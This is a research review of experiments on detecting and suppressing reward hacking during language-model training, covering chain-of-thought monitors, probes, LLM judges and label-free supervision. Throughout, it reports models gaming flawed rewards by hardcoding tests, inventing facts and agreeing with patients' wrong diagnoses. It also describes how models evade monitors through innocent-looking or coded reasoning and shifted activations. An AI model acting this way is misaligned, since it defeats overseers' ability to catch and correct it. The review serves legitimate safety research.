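Suppose the information gap is 0.01 nats and the elicitation error is 0.04 nats. The monitor's accuracy is then at most √0.1, or about 32 percentage points, below the optimum. Closing the information gap would lower that limit to 28 points, while eliminating the elicitation error would lower it to 14. Because these figures only limit the shortfall, the actual gain in accuracy from either change could be smaller or larger than the drop in the limit.

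### An oracle reward and a reward without labels

Anwar and colleagues also tested whether training can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. They used reinforcement learning in three environments with flawed rewards:

- MBPP is a set of short Python problems. The model sees two test cases and earns the task reward if its code passes both, so it can simply write in the two expected answers. A third, hidden test shows whether the code is general.
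- BigMath is a set of hard mathematics questions. The checker accepts the right answer, but it also accepts any negative number.
- In Lean4, the model translates a mathematical statement into the formal language Lean 4. It earns the task reward if the translation compiles, even if the meaning has changed.

In Lean4, the ground truth is the verdict of an LLM judge that compares the translation with the original, so the oracle can be wrong. The BigMath answer key is also imperfect, giving 1/5 for one problem whose exact answer is slightly larger.

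The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on MBPP and BigMath, and a coding version of it on Lean4. For MBPP and BigMath, the monitor was another copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which saw the prompt and the reasoning but not the output. To make sure the models would discover the hacks, the researchers did some fine-tuning on hacked code for MBPP and put hints about negative numbers in the BigMath system prompt.

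They compared four reward settings. The first used the task reward alone, and the second added a monitor reward for attempts the monitor didn't flag. The third also added an oracle reward, which was +1 when the monitor's verdict matched the ground truth and −1 when it didn't. The fourth replaced the oracle reward with a mutual-information reward, which needs no labels. For reference, they also trained models on the true reward, which is given only for solutions that are actually correct.

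The mutual-information reward favours reasoning that is closely tied to the output. For each prompt x the model writes 16 chains of thought with their outputs, and the estimate for an output o with its own reasoning z is

Î = ln π(o | z, x) − ln [average of π(o | z′, x) over all 16 chains of thought z′]

If an output has probability 0.08 after its own reasoning and 0.01 on average across the group, Î is ln 8, or about 2.1. The researchers divide this by the output's length, scale it and cap it.

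They justify the reward with an identity:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

The reward is designed to raise the left side, while a monitor depends on the first term on the right. The last term covers information about the output that is unrelated to the label, such as the output's style. Reasoning can therefore reveal a lot about the output but nothing about whether it is a hack.

The appendix tables give these final figures, which average three training runs for MBPP and BigMath and two for Lean4.

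| Reward | MBPP: monitor accuracy | MBPP: hacking | BigMath: monitor accuracy | BigMath: hacking | Lean4: monitor accuracy | Lean4: hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 92.5% | 95.7% | 31.9% | 99.1% | 16.0% | 85.1% |
| Task + monitor | 28.5% | 72.0% | 6.4% | 96.9% | 0.8% | 98.4% |
| Task + monitor + oracle | 94.4% | 5.5% | 94.4% | 0.7% | 80.8% | 6.3% |
| Task + monitor + mutual information | 88.9% | 11.9% | 94.3% | 1.3% | 51.2% | 25.8% |
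| True reward | 92.1% | 7.0% | 90.2% | 2.6% | 78.7% | 7.2% |

With only the monitor reward added, the models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and hack anyway. The label-free reward largely prevented this on MBPP and BigMath, where monitor accuracy came within six points of the oracle result. On Lean4, monitor accuracy was about 30 points behind the oracle result.

A monitor can have high accuracy without catching hacks when hacks are rare. After oracle training on BigMath, only 0.65% of attempts were hacks, so a monitor that never flagged anything would have been right more than 99% of the time, compared with 94.4% for the real monitor. On MBPP, never flagging would have been right about 94.5% of the time, practically the same as the real monitor. The experiment doesn't measure uplift over a prompt-only monitor, and these figures give little reason to think there was much uplift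 by the end of training.

The hacking rates are better evidence. The label-free reward recovered 90% of the reduction in hacking between the task-plus-monitor baseline and the oracle ceiling on MBPP, 99% on BigMath and 79% on Lean4. It recovered less of the gain in correct solutions, with 85% on MBPP, 73% on BigMath and 72% on Lean4. On BigMath, the model got 19.0% of answers right with the label-free reward, 25.6% with the oracle reward and 1.4% at baseline.

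On Lean4, the label-free runs had a much higher mutual-information estimate than the oracle runs (0.059 compared with 0.018) but much lower monitor accuracy. This would be expected if part of the reward went to information that a monitor can't use. The models also copied their whole output into the reasoning in 53% of samples, which never happened under the true reward. But removing the copied text barely changed monitor accuracy, so copying doesn't explain the improvement over the baseline.

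The results held up fairly well with other models. A repeat of the Lean4 experiment with Gemma-4-12B-IT, which did not include an oracle run, ended with 18% hacking under the label-free reward and 98% when only the monitor reward was added. On BigMath, a distilled DeepSeek model needed more tuning and gave fewer correct answers than it did under the true reward. The need for tuning is a weakness of the method, because the right scale and cap varied between models and environments, and Anwar and colleagues judged the settings partly by hacking and true pass rates. A team with no ground truth would have to choose them some other way.

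### Is the oracle reward an upper bound?

The oracle method, which Anwar and colleagues call a conceptual benchmark, rewards a model when one fixed monitor agrees with the ground truth. Because it rewards agreement rather than good behaviour, its result does not establish an upper bound on what any reward could achieve. A model that hacks every time and admits it in its reasoning would receive the full oracle reward. The MBPP models trained on the task reward alone came close to this. They hacked on 95.7% of attempts, often with reasoning that openly mentioned hardcoding, and the monitor was right 92.5% of the time.

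The oracle reward reduces hacking because of how it combines with the task and monitor rewards. In MBPP, the task reward is 1 for passing the visible tests and 0 otherwise, and the monitor reward is +1 or −1. Assuming, for illustration, that the oracle reward has equal weight, the totals are as follows.

| Attempt | Task + monitor | Task + monitor + oracle | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution, not flagged | 2 | 3 | 1 |
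| Honest failure, not flagged | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Concealed hack, not flagged | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Open hack, flagged | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Without the oracle reward, a concealed hack earns as much as an honest solution and more than an honest failure. The oracle reward changes this by making a hack, concealed or not, earn less than an honest failure. The true reward gives zero for both hacks and honest failures, so a model that can't solve a problem has no incentive to fail honestly rather than hack. This may be why hacking was slightly lower with the oracle reward than with the true reward in all three environments, although the gap on MBPP was about as large as the variation between runs. These results provide no evidence that training on the true reward sets a lower limit on hacking.

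The ceiling also depends on the monitor. When Anwar and colleagues used a Llama monitor with a carefully adjusted prompt on BigMath, two of the three runs with only the monitor reward added ended with little hacking and did about as well as runs on the true reward. In the third run, the model learned to evade the monitor. A funder who had seen only the original Qwen results would have thought the oracle reward had far more to add.

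The oracle run is best treated as a strong reference point for this monitor, these reward weights and this training method. It is also cheap for AI research. The researchers estimate that a training run costs about $100 on average, so five reward settings with three runs each would cost around $1,500.

### Where to spend on a weak monitor

A team whose monitor does badly can use a simple test to help distinguish an information gap from elicitation error. The team shows the monitor the actual outputs, which act as an oracle for its predictions, and checks whether it labels them correctly. If it still makes many mistakes, elicitation error is a large part of the problem.

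Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger part for current language models, and think it is generally easier to reduce. Before using the Llama monitor in training, they adjusted its prompt on 1,000 saved BigMath attempts, half of them hacks. The share of innocent attempts it wrongly flagged fell from 53.1% to 13.4%. However, the new prompt described the known exploit, and a team looking for unknown hacks couldn't write one like it. The sensible first steps for reducing elicitation error are clearer instructions and a set of labelled examples, followed by a more capable judge if those aren't enough.

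If the monitor judges outputs well but can't predict them from the reasoning, better instructions will probably help less. One remedy is to use the monitored model as its own monitor. In theory, this makes the information gap zero because q and π are then the same. Anwar and colleagues point to an experiment by Stickland and Korbak in which a model trained to write coded reasoning was its own best monitor. However, a model willing to hide its behaviour may not report it honestly as the monitor.

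The label-free reward doesn't reliably close an information gap. It uses the monitored model's own probabilities, so reasoning in a private code can score well as long as the model itself can use it. Anwar and colleagues saw signs of this in another experiment, in which they rewarded a 3B-parameter model for solving simple equations while convincing the monitor that it would fail. In one of the five runs with the label-free reward, the model's reasoning became heavily coded and had by far the highest mutual-information estimate, but the model's performance on the equations collapsed.

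Sometimes the reasoning doesn't contain the information a monitor needs, and no monitor that reads only the reasoning can do better. The team then has to train the model to explain itself more fully, or give the monitor something else to read, such as outputs or activations. An ideal monitor that reads outputs is at least as accurate as an ideal monitor that reads reasoning. With real monitors, reading the reasoning can work better, because it may state explicitly what a limited monitor would miss in code. The team should test its actual monitor on both before switching.

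## Experiments with perfect and imperfect monitors against reward hacking

Aria Wong, Josh Engels and Neel Nanda trained a small model on coding problems whose tests had a flaw, using a perfect monitor and then a series of worse ones. The model wrote no chain of thought, so the monitors read its answers or its activations. The researchers posted their first round of experiments, *Steering RL Training*, on 29 December 2025, and reported a larger second round in a November 2026 paper. After the first round, it looked as though a real monitor could do about as well as a perfect one, but the second round gave much less reason to think so.

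### The first round: penalties and screening

The model was Qwen3-4B, which has four billion parameters, and the problems came from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Each prompt named the function that would test the solution but didn't mention that the model could replace it. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. When it trained without a monitor, it began hacking within about 80 to 100 steps in every run. By the end, about 79% of its answers to test problems were reward hacks, and another 14% solved the problem but also replaced the test function.

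*Steering RL Training* compares two ways of using a monitor's flags. A penalty lowers the reward for a flagged attempt, while screening drops the attempt from training. Passing the tests earned 3.0 points and correct formatting earned 0.5. The penalty was 3.0, so a flagged hack kept only 0.5.

With a ground-truth monitor, the penalty reduced hacking to about 0% and screening reduced it to 0.9%. The researchers had expected screening to eliminate hacking, since no hack contributed to the training. They think some hacking remained because screening did not discourage related habits. The ground truth counted an attempt as a hack only if the solution was wrong, so a model that replaced the test function but also solved the problem still earned full reward, and the habit of replacing the function could spread. A penalty discourages this habit because an attempt that replaces the function and gets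 the problem wrong scores lower than correct attempts at the same problem.

Also surprisingly, both ground-truth settings produced better coders than training without the loophole did. Wong, Engels and Nanda suggest that the model may try something like hacking even when there is no loophole, or that hacking goes together with poor reasoning. Neither explanation fits the rewards very well in the penalty setting. A penalised hack still earns 0.5 points, the same as a wrong answer when there is no loophole, and a correct answer earns 3.5 in both settings. A perfect monitor with this penalty therefore gives the model almost no reason to behave differently from one trained on sound tests.

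The remaining possible explanations are the slightly different prompts and chance. The researchers found the improvement statistically significant, but their test compared scores on individual problems after averaging over three training runs, so it gives little idea of how much another three runs would differ.

### A probe that beat a more accurate monitor

The researchers also used simulated monitors to learn how accurate a real monitor would have to be. With a 90% accurate simulated monitor and a penalty, one run in three ended in hacking, and the average hacking rate was 15%. With a probe and a penalty, none of the three runs ended in hacking, and the final hacking rate was 0%, even though the probe was only 80% accurate during training.

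Wong and her colleagues thought the probe might be detecting early signs of a hack before the model had fully learned it. Another possible explanation is that accuracy was the wrong basis for comparison. Each run with the probe penalty produced about 51,200 attempts, at most three of which were hacks, so nearly all of the probe's mistakes must have been false alarms on honest attempts. An 80% accurate probe that flags a fifth of the honest attempts and catches almost every hack can deter hacking better than a 90% accurate monitor that misses a tenth of the hacks.

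The LLM judge in this round, Claude Haiku 4.5, shows the same pattern in a more extreme form. Its accuracy during training was only about 50%, but it caught roughly 85% to 95% of hacks, and using it as a penalty gave some protection against hacking. Its false alarms caused the model being trained to learn less about coding. Across all the monitors, higher accuracy was associated with better coding performance, but there was no statistically significant relationship between accuracy and hacking.

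At the same accuracy, screening harmed coding performance by about 2.3 percentage points less than penalties did, but it was less reliable against hacking. The model hacked in two of three runs when the judge screened attempts and in one of three when the probe did. This was partly because a monitor with many false alarms can screen out more than half of a batch. The few hacks it misses then make up a large part of what remains, and training reinforces them quickly.

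### The second round: ten runs per setting

In November 2026, Wong and colleagues reported experiments in three environments, the first of which was a revised version of the coding environment. They doubled the length of the coding runs to 400 steps and ran every experiment with ten seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in a run, including the order of the training problems). They counted a run as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct answers at some point, or if the model's answers degenerated until the number of correct ones was less than half what it had been before training.

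Most runs with an ordinary probe or judge penalty ended in hacking. After training against the judge, the model coded slightly better than it had before training, but far worse than a model trained without the loophole. After training against the probe, it coded slightly worse than before. Simulated monitors at 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat these real monitors at suppressing hacking and improving coding, even though the probe had been 76% accurate and the judge 86% accurate on test examples before training.

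In December, a probe ranked ahead of a more accurate simulated monitor, but the later round did not reproduce this ranking. The December ranking depended on a single hacked run out of three, and the two rounds used very different probes.

| | December 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per setting | 3 | 10 |
| Training steps (coding) | 200 | 400 |
| Probe's training examples | Hacks of this loophole and two similar ones | Deception and sycophancy in unrelated tasks |
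| Probe's AUC before use | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Main judge | Claude Haiku 4.5, with examples of test tampering in its prompt | Qwen3 235B, with a general description of reward hacking |
| Runs that hacked with the probe penalty | 0 of 3 | Most |

AUC is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen hack a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. The December probe's training data already included the loophole that the model would discover. A team worried about unknown hacks can't train a probe that way, so the November probe is a fairer test of what such a team could build.

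In the second round, Wong and colleagues also trained a probe to detect the loophole, using answers from three unmonitored runs. They then repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty, and the model didn't hack in any of them. The probe also suppressed hacking with seven new seeds, although in those runs the model's activations changed in a way that lowered the probe's scores. These runs used an easier set of problems, so they aren't directly comparable with the main experiments, but they suggest that the December result applies mostly to probes trained to detect the relevant loophole.

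The ceiling for screening also changed, with four of the ten runs that used ground-truth labels now ending in hacking. This happened for the reason suggested in December, which was that the labels did not count attempts that replaced the test function without being complete hacks. If 40% of such runs hack, three runs in a row have about a 22% chance of showing no hacking, so the first round could easily have missed the problem. The longer training also gave the habit more time to spread.

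### Errors a model can learn and errors it can't

A simulated monitor with 90% accuracy misses one hack in ten regardless of the hack's style, so no style earns more reward than another and training does not favor any of them.

Suppose a real monitor also misses one hack in ten, but always the same kind. The model starts by writing ten styles of hack equally often, and the monitor always catches nine of them and never catches the tenth. At first, the average reward for hacking is the same as with the simulated monitor. But hacks in the tenth style earn 3.5 points each and the rest earn 0.5, so training shifts the model towards the tenth style. If the shift is complete, the monitor catches no hacks, although it hasn't changed.

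Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, found this pattern across much of the research on verifiers, the programs or models that decide whether an answer earns a reward. In their survey of 58 studies, they call errors random if the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format. The distinction also applies to monitors, because missing a hack has the same effect as accepting a wrong answer.

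Random errors in the reward mostly slow learning down. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without the errors. A Llama model in the study collapsed when 30% were reversed, so tolerance varies a good deal between models.

Systematic errors can do far more damage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Gupta and Joshi report experiments with deliberately faulty verifiers. When a verifier always accepted answers containing a trigger word, the share of problems the model solved fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. Another verifier accepted answers with its trigger only half the time, and the model didn't learn to exploit it. A model learns to exploit an error only if it comes across the error and is rewarded for it reliably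 enough.

### The reward arithmetic

A model may also hack without fooling the monitor at all, if hacking pays better than honest work even after the penalties. Whether it does depends on three quantities:

- r is the fraction of hacks that the monitor catches.
- f is the fraction of honest attempts that it wrongly flags.
- s is the fraction of honest attempts that solve the problem.

With 3.5 points for passing, 0.5 for code that compiles but fails, and a penalty of 3.0,

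expected reward for hacking = 3.5 − 3r

expected reward for an honest attempt = 0.5 + 3s − 3f

Around the time hacking broke out, honest attempts solved about 35% of problems. A simulated 90% monitor catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts. According to Wong and colleagues, hacking then earns a reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt earns 1.25.

The two rewards are equal when r − f = 1 − s. For a simulated monitor, whose errors are equally common on hacks and honest attempts, this gives a simple rule:

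break-even accuracy = 1 − s / 2

At a solve rate of 35%, the break-even accuracy is 82.5%. The same formulas also apply to the real monitors, using the rates Wong and colleagues measured before training.

| Monitor | Hacks caught | Honest attempts flagged | Reward for hacking | Reward for honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 3.50 | 1.55 |
| Ground truth | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 1.55 |
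| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 82.5% accurate | 82.5% | 17.5% | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 235B judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Ordinary probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

The judge's 86% accuracy was above the break-even figure, but hacking still yielded slightly more reward than honesty because the judge's errors were mostly missed hacks, which overall accuracy doesn't distinguish from other errors. The ordinary probe missed about half of the hacks, so the model had a strong incentive to hack even before it learned any evasion. Low catch rates alone therefore explain some of the real monitors' failure.

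But low catch rates can't fully explain the results. The 70% simulated monitor leaves the model with about as much incentive to hack as the probe does, and much more than the judge does, yet it matched or beat both. The most likely reason is that the model could learn the real monitors' weak spots, while the simulated one had none. Frequent random penalties may also have delayed the model's discovery of the loophole. Something similar seems to have happened in December, when none of the three runs with a 70% simulated monitor and a penalty ended above 20% hacking, even though hacking still had the higher expected reward.

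GRPO, the training algorithm in both rounds, compares attempts at the same problem, so training could favour hacks on hard problems even though honesty had a higher expected reward on average across all problems. If the model can't solve a problem at all, s is zero for that problem, and at this penalty hacking has a higher expected reward than honest failure under any monitor that makes mistakes. For the December run in which the model hacked despite a 90% simulated monitor, *Steering RL Training* gives an expected reward of 0.8 for hacking and 0.5 for a wrong but unflagged answer.

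Raising the penalty to 4.0 points would help. With the same monitor, hacking would then earn an average of −0.1, while an honest failure would earn an average of 0.1, allowing for the one in ten that the monitor wrongly flags. But each false alarm on a correct solution would also take away 4.0 points, and the model might learn less about coding.

### How evasion develops

When penalties were small or infrequent, the model in the second round simply hacked and incurred them. Stronger penalties made evasion more worthwhile. Wong and colleagues distinguish two ways of evading probes. In semantic evasion, the model learns to write the kinds of hacks that the probe already missed before training. In representation evasion, the model's activations change so that the probe gives the same text a lower score than it would have before training.

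The researchers separated semantic evasion from representation evasion by giving the same answers to the original and trained models and comparing the probe's scores. In every run with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came before representation evasion, which began once hacking was already common. The training algorithm received only the penalty and had no access to the probe's internal workings. Some earlier work had suggested that the penalty alone wouldn't be enough to cause representation evasion. Most of the change occurred in the layer that the probe read and in one nearby layer.

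During training with the judge, a growing share of the hacks included text that presented the code as legitimate. Individual features of the answers correlated only weakly with the judge's mistakes, but the evasion also worked on judges the model had never trained against. In the runs examined, the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. A team that checks its training judge with a second judge may therefore get less independent confirmation than it expects.

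A lack of hacking does not prove that a monitor still works. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the model never took up hacking, so its answers made the run look like a complete success. But when the researchers tested the probe on a stored set of hacks, using the trained model's activations, it caught only 48% of them, down from 89% before training. Early false alarms had led training to lower the probe's scores, which also made the probe worse at recognising real hacks.

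The heaviest penalties produced another kind of failure, in which answers made no real attempt at the problem. When the penalty rose in proportion to the probe's score and was twice as large as usual, 40% of runs degenerated this way. These answers avoided the penalty because they contained nothing for the probe to flag. This happened in only 12 of 670 runs overall, but it means that a low count of hacks isn't enough to call a run successful.

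### What narrowed the gap

Stronger judges helped. Before training, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B had almost the same accuracy on the test examples (85.2% and 85.7%) and caught the same share of hacks. But the model solved 19.4% of problems after training against GLM 5.1 and only 12.7% after training against Qwen3 235B. GLM 5.1 also lost less accuracy during training. Comparing the two judges only before training would have given no reason to prefer GLM 5.1. Letting the judges reason before answering improved results for Qwen3 235B and worsened them for GLM 5.1.

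Gupta and Joshi's survey has similar examples. In one, a verifier was far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker on fixed answers, but using it as the reward improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

Another remedy was to lower the threshold, so that the monitor caught more hacks but also raised more false alarms. The ordinary coding probe caught 13% of hacks at its highest threshold and 88% at its lowest, where it also flagged 40% of honest answers. Wong and colleagues measured the ratio of the size of the average penalty to the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps of each run. Runs with a higher ratio had less hacking (a correlation of −0.65). They also tended to have more representation evasion, but that relationship was weaker.

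Screening eliminated representation evasion for probes, because screened attempts provide no reward signal about the probe during training. The model could still use semantic evasion, and it hacked in some of these runs. Screening brought no benefit for judges.

Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. On the standard training set, where the model began by solving about 20% of problems, every unmonitored run hacked. On an easy set, where it began at 49%, only 60% of runs hacked, and hacking started about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the easy runs made almost no difference, so the runs that didn't hack don't seem to have just needed more time. The lower hacking rate fits the break-even accuracy, which falls from 90% at a solve rate of 20% to about 75% at a solve rate of 49%, because a model that can earn the reward without hacking has less to gain from a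 loophole.

Using a correct verifier on only some training steps can also help, according to Gupta and Joshi's account of *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. When one replaced the faulty verifier on every tenth step, training that would have stalled only slowed down. Preventing the worst collapses took a correct verifier on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the feature that the faulty verifier rewarded. Few teams could get ground truth that often, so this method looks more useful against mild errors than serious ones.

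### Medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues tested whether the lessons applied outside coding by combining them in two other environments, with lower thresholds and easier training data in each. They used screening instead of penalties in the runs with a probe, and a more capable judge in the runs with a judge.

In the medical environment, a patient's message ended with a leading question suggesting a diagnosis that was wrong half the time. The model received a reward of 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for an incorrect answer that agreed with the patient. Although the correct answer always earned a higher reward, the model learned to go along with patients' mistaken suggestions. An ordinary probe penalty made no difference. Compared with unmonitored training, the improved probe setup reduced this form of hacking by 22.4 percentage points and medical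 performance by 1.2 points, while the improved judge setup reduced hacking by 23.2 points with no loss of performance. Both brought hacking down to the level of a model trained without the loophole.

The probe in the improved setup was a poor detector by most standards, catching 75% of the hacks in a test set but also flagging 48% of the innocent answers. Used as a penalty, it would have punished many good answers, but with screening the main drawback was lost training data. Only a training run could have shown that such a monitor was good enough.

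For the biographies, the model was rewarded for detail, factual correctness and quality of writing. Detail counted double, and the model learned to exploit this by inventing facts. An answer counted as a hack if it scored highly for detail and under 0.20 for correctness. The ordinary judge gave no protection, but the improved judge setup cut hacking by 86.2 points, almost eliminating it. The improved probe setup cut it by only 9 points. The probe caught 68% of the hacks in its test set but only about 30% of those that appeared during training.

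The improved judge was successful but recovered only 55% of the headroom in truthfulness. The average correctness score was 0.11 without a monitor, 0.32 with the improved judge and 0.49 after training without the loophole. The overall performance score is misleading here because it fell from 1.46 without a monitor to 1.25 with the improved judge. Without a monitor, the model's invented biographies gained more from their extra detail than they lost by being false. A ceiling test that used only this score would have ranked the dishonest model higher.

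The researchers' claims have also changed between versions of the work. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an intermediate version with only the coding and medical environments, reports that the best interventions performed about as well as loophole-free training, without a significant increase in hacking. In an abstract for the ICML 2026 conference, Wong and colleagues claimed that improved monitors cut hacking from 70–100% to 0%. In the November paper, they claimed that hacking returned to its levels before training in some cases, and warned that no method removed it completely without some loss of performance.

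Several features of these experiments probably make them easier than real use. The researchers knew every loophole in advance, and they used labelled examples from the same environments to help choose thresholds for the judges and for the medical and biography probes. The model was also small and didn't reason before answering. A larger model might find subtler hacks or better ways around a monitor. Other work doesn't yet fill this gap. Gupta and Joshi found that, of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

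### Predicting how a real monitor will do

An oracle run tests whether a particular use of correct flags would work. The ground-truth penalty did very well in December, so it was reasonable to try building a better monitor for penalties. Ground-truth screening failed in four of ten runs in the second round, and a more accurate detector of the same hacks wouldn't have prevented that, because the labels were too narrow. A real monitor that also flags unsuccessful attempts to hack could do better with screening than this oracle did. The oracle reward for chains of thought was likewise only a reference point that could be beaten.

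A run with a simulated monitor predicts the result for a monitor that has the same error rates and no pattern the model can learn, so the prediction is too optimistic for most real monitors. It also depends on how closely the error rates match, and the December probe shows what can go wrong when the monitors match only in overall accuracy. Copying the real monitor's two error rates separately would be better. To imitate the Qwen3 235B judge, for instance, the simulated monitor would miss 33% of the hacks and flag 3.5% of the honest attempts, both at random. If the real judge then did worse than its imitation, the difference would be a fair estimate of the harm from patterned errors and evasion. Wong and colleagues used equal error rates for hacks and honest attempts, so their results give only a rough idea of that difference.

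Bad results from a well-matched simulation are more informative than good ones. If random errors at a monitor's expected rates allow reward hacking, a real monitor with the same rates will probably fail too, and the team can try a larger penalty, easier problems or a more sensitive threshold before it builds anything. A good result justifies a trial of the real monitor, but the team should plan for some loss to evasion. The trial should include enough runs to catch a failure that occurs in only a minority of them, and the team should measure the monitor's catch rate again on the trained model, because training may have changed it.

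## Experiments that compare training without true labels to training with them

For some tasks, the people training a model can't tell good answers from bad ones, so they have no reliable labels to train it on. Researchers study this problem on tasks where they do know the answers. They train one copy of a model without the true labels and compare it with a copy trained with them.

In weak-to-strong training, a weak model labels the data used to train a stronger one. The weak model stands in for human supervisors, and the strong model for a future AI system more capable than its supervisors. Burns and colleagues introduced this set-up in 2023 and found that the strong model could outperform its weak supervisor but did not perform as well as it did when trained on true labels. Several later studies report matching that performance, at least on some datasets.

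### Performance gap recovered

Most of these studies use a measure from Burns and colleagues called performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the share of the gap between the weak supervisor's score and the ceiling that the student recovers. If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 80%, PGR is 0.75.

PGR is less reliable when the gap is small. With a gap of 20 points, a one-point error in the student's accuracy changes PGR by 0.05. If the ceiling were 62%, the gap would be two points and the same error would change PGR by 0.5. A student with a true accuracy of 61% would have closed half of that gap, but if it were measured at 62%, it would seem to have closed all of it. Errors of this size are normal, since the standard error for a model with 80% accuracy is about 1.3 points on a test set of 1,000 questions.

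*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* reports an extreme case, in which one weak-to-strong method had a PGR of 1,537.5%. The ceiling model in that setting beat the weak supervisor by only about 0.08 points, or one example in a test set of 1,222. The student beat the supervisor by about 1.2 points, roughly fifteen times that gap.

The choice of baseline can matter just as much. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) measures recovery from the untrained student's score instead of the weak teacher's. In one multiple-choice setting, the teacher got 52.6% of questions right. The student got 77.3% right before training, 84.9% after training on selected weak labels and 85.2% after training on true labels, so the method recovered 96% of the available gain over the untrained student.

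Measuring from the teacher's score would raise the recovery to 99%, but the student would already have scored 76% on that scale before training. When a student starts far ahead of its teacher, this measure credits the training method with what the student could already do.

### Labels that a model generates for itself

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) used no weak supervisor in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They had a pretrained model label the data, then trained it on its own labels. They argue that such a model has already learned concepts like truth and helpfulness, so training only needs to draw them out.

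Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together. It gives each possible set a score:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, as the sum of the labels' log probabilities. A contradiction is a pair of labels that can't both be right, such as "true" for two different answers to the same maths problem. Without the contradiction term, the method could get a high score by giving every example the same label. α sets the balance between the two terms.

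The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most likely given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score goes up. It sometimes also keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it escape a poor start, but it does this less often as the search goes on.

The results were close to the ceiling on three tasks where the researchers had true labels.

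| Task | Before training | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | about 48% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA: is this answer true or a common misconception? | about 60% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Blog posts: which of two authors is male? | | 79.7% | 80.5% |

ICM recovered about 96% of the gap between the untrained model and one trained on true labels on GSM8K, and 97% on TruthfulQA. Wen and colleagues were suspicious of results so close to training on true labels, so they repeated the experiment on a copy of the data with the labels removed. One of them also replicated the findings independently, using different code and a different model.

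The blog task is the closest of the three to the situation that motivates this research. Human annotators got only 60% of the test pairs right, so their labels would have made poor training data. The researchers still had ground truth because the bloggers had stated their own gender. A task like this lets them test better-than-human supervision without relying on human judgement of the result.

On a fourth task, judging which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless, ICM reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for training on human labels. This doesn't show that ICM passed a ceiling, because the human-label score came from training on noisy labels. Each training label came from one annotator, while the test labels came from a majority vote of four.

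Label accuracy alone doesn't explain ICM's success. When Wen and colleagues added random errors to true labels to match the accuracy of ICM's labels exactly, the model did substantially worse with the corrupted labels than with ICM's. Burns and colleagues had found the reverse for a weak supervisor, whose real errors did more harm than random ones. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels work better because they agree with the model's own understanding of the task.

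The researchers also showed a clear limit of ICM with a task designed to be impossible for it. They told the model to judge which of two poems was better, but the "right" answer was always the poem that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model could have learned this odd preference from true labels but not from its own idea of a good poem.

Results with Claude 4 Sonnet, a much larger model, were mixed. The researchers trained reward models on 5,000 pairs of replies and compared ICM with human labels of the quality Anthropic uses in production. The human labels gave better results on average. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models were close to chance, but the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. However, ICM with 5,000 unlabelled pairs beat human supervision with 512 labelled pairs by 6%. The reference score therefore depends on the number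 of human labels as well as their quality.

An assistant trained with the ICM reward model nevertheless matched one trained with the human-supervised reward model on average. The ICM-trained assistant scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. The scores came from another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, so this comparison has no ground truth.

### Where label-free methods break

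Standard benchmarks may make these methods look better than they are. In many of them, nothing in the data is more prominent to the model than truth, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has a definite answer. For *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, researchers from Anthropic and its fellows programme (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) built datasets that lacked each of these properties.

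They compared two families of methods, each with its own ceiling. In the prompting methods, a language model reads a claim, and the claim's score is how much more likely the model finds "true" than "false" as the next word. The main label-free version, bootstrapped few-shot, has the model label some examples, puts the labeled examples in the prompt, and repeats the process. It produces labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute. The ceiling, which they call "golden few-shot", uses the same kind of prompt with true labels on the examples.

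The other methods use probes. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) trains a probe to give confident, opposite outputs when "yes" and "no" follow the same question. The easy-to-hard method trains a probe on true labels from a much simpler task, comparing the sizes of numbers, in the hope that it will also work on the hard task. The ceiling is a probe trained on true labels from the hard task. Because prompts and probes have separate ceilings, the researchers can distinguish the effect of missing labels from the difference between prompts and probes.

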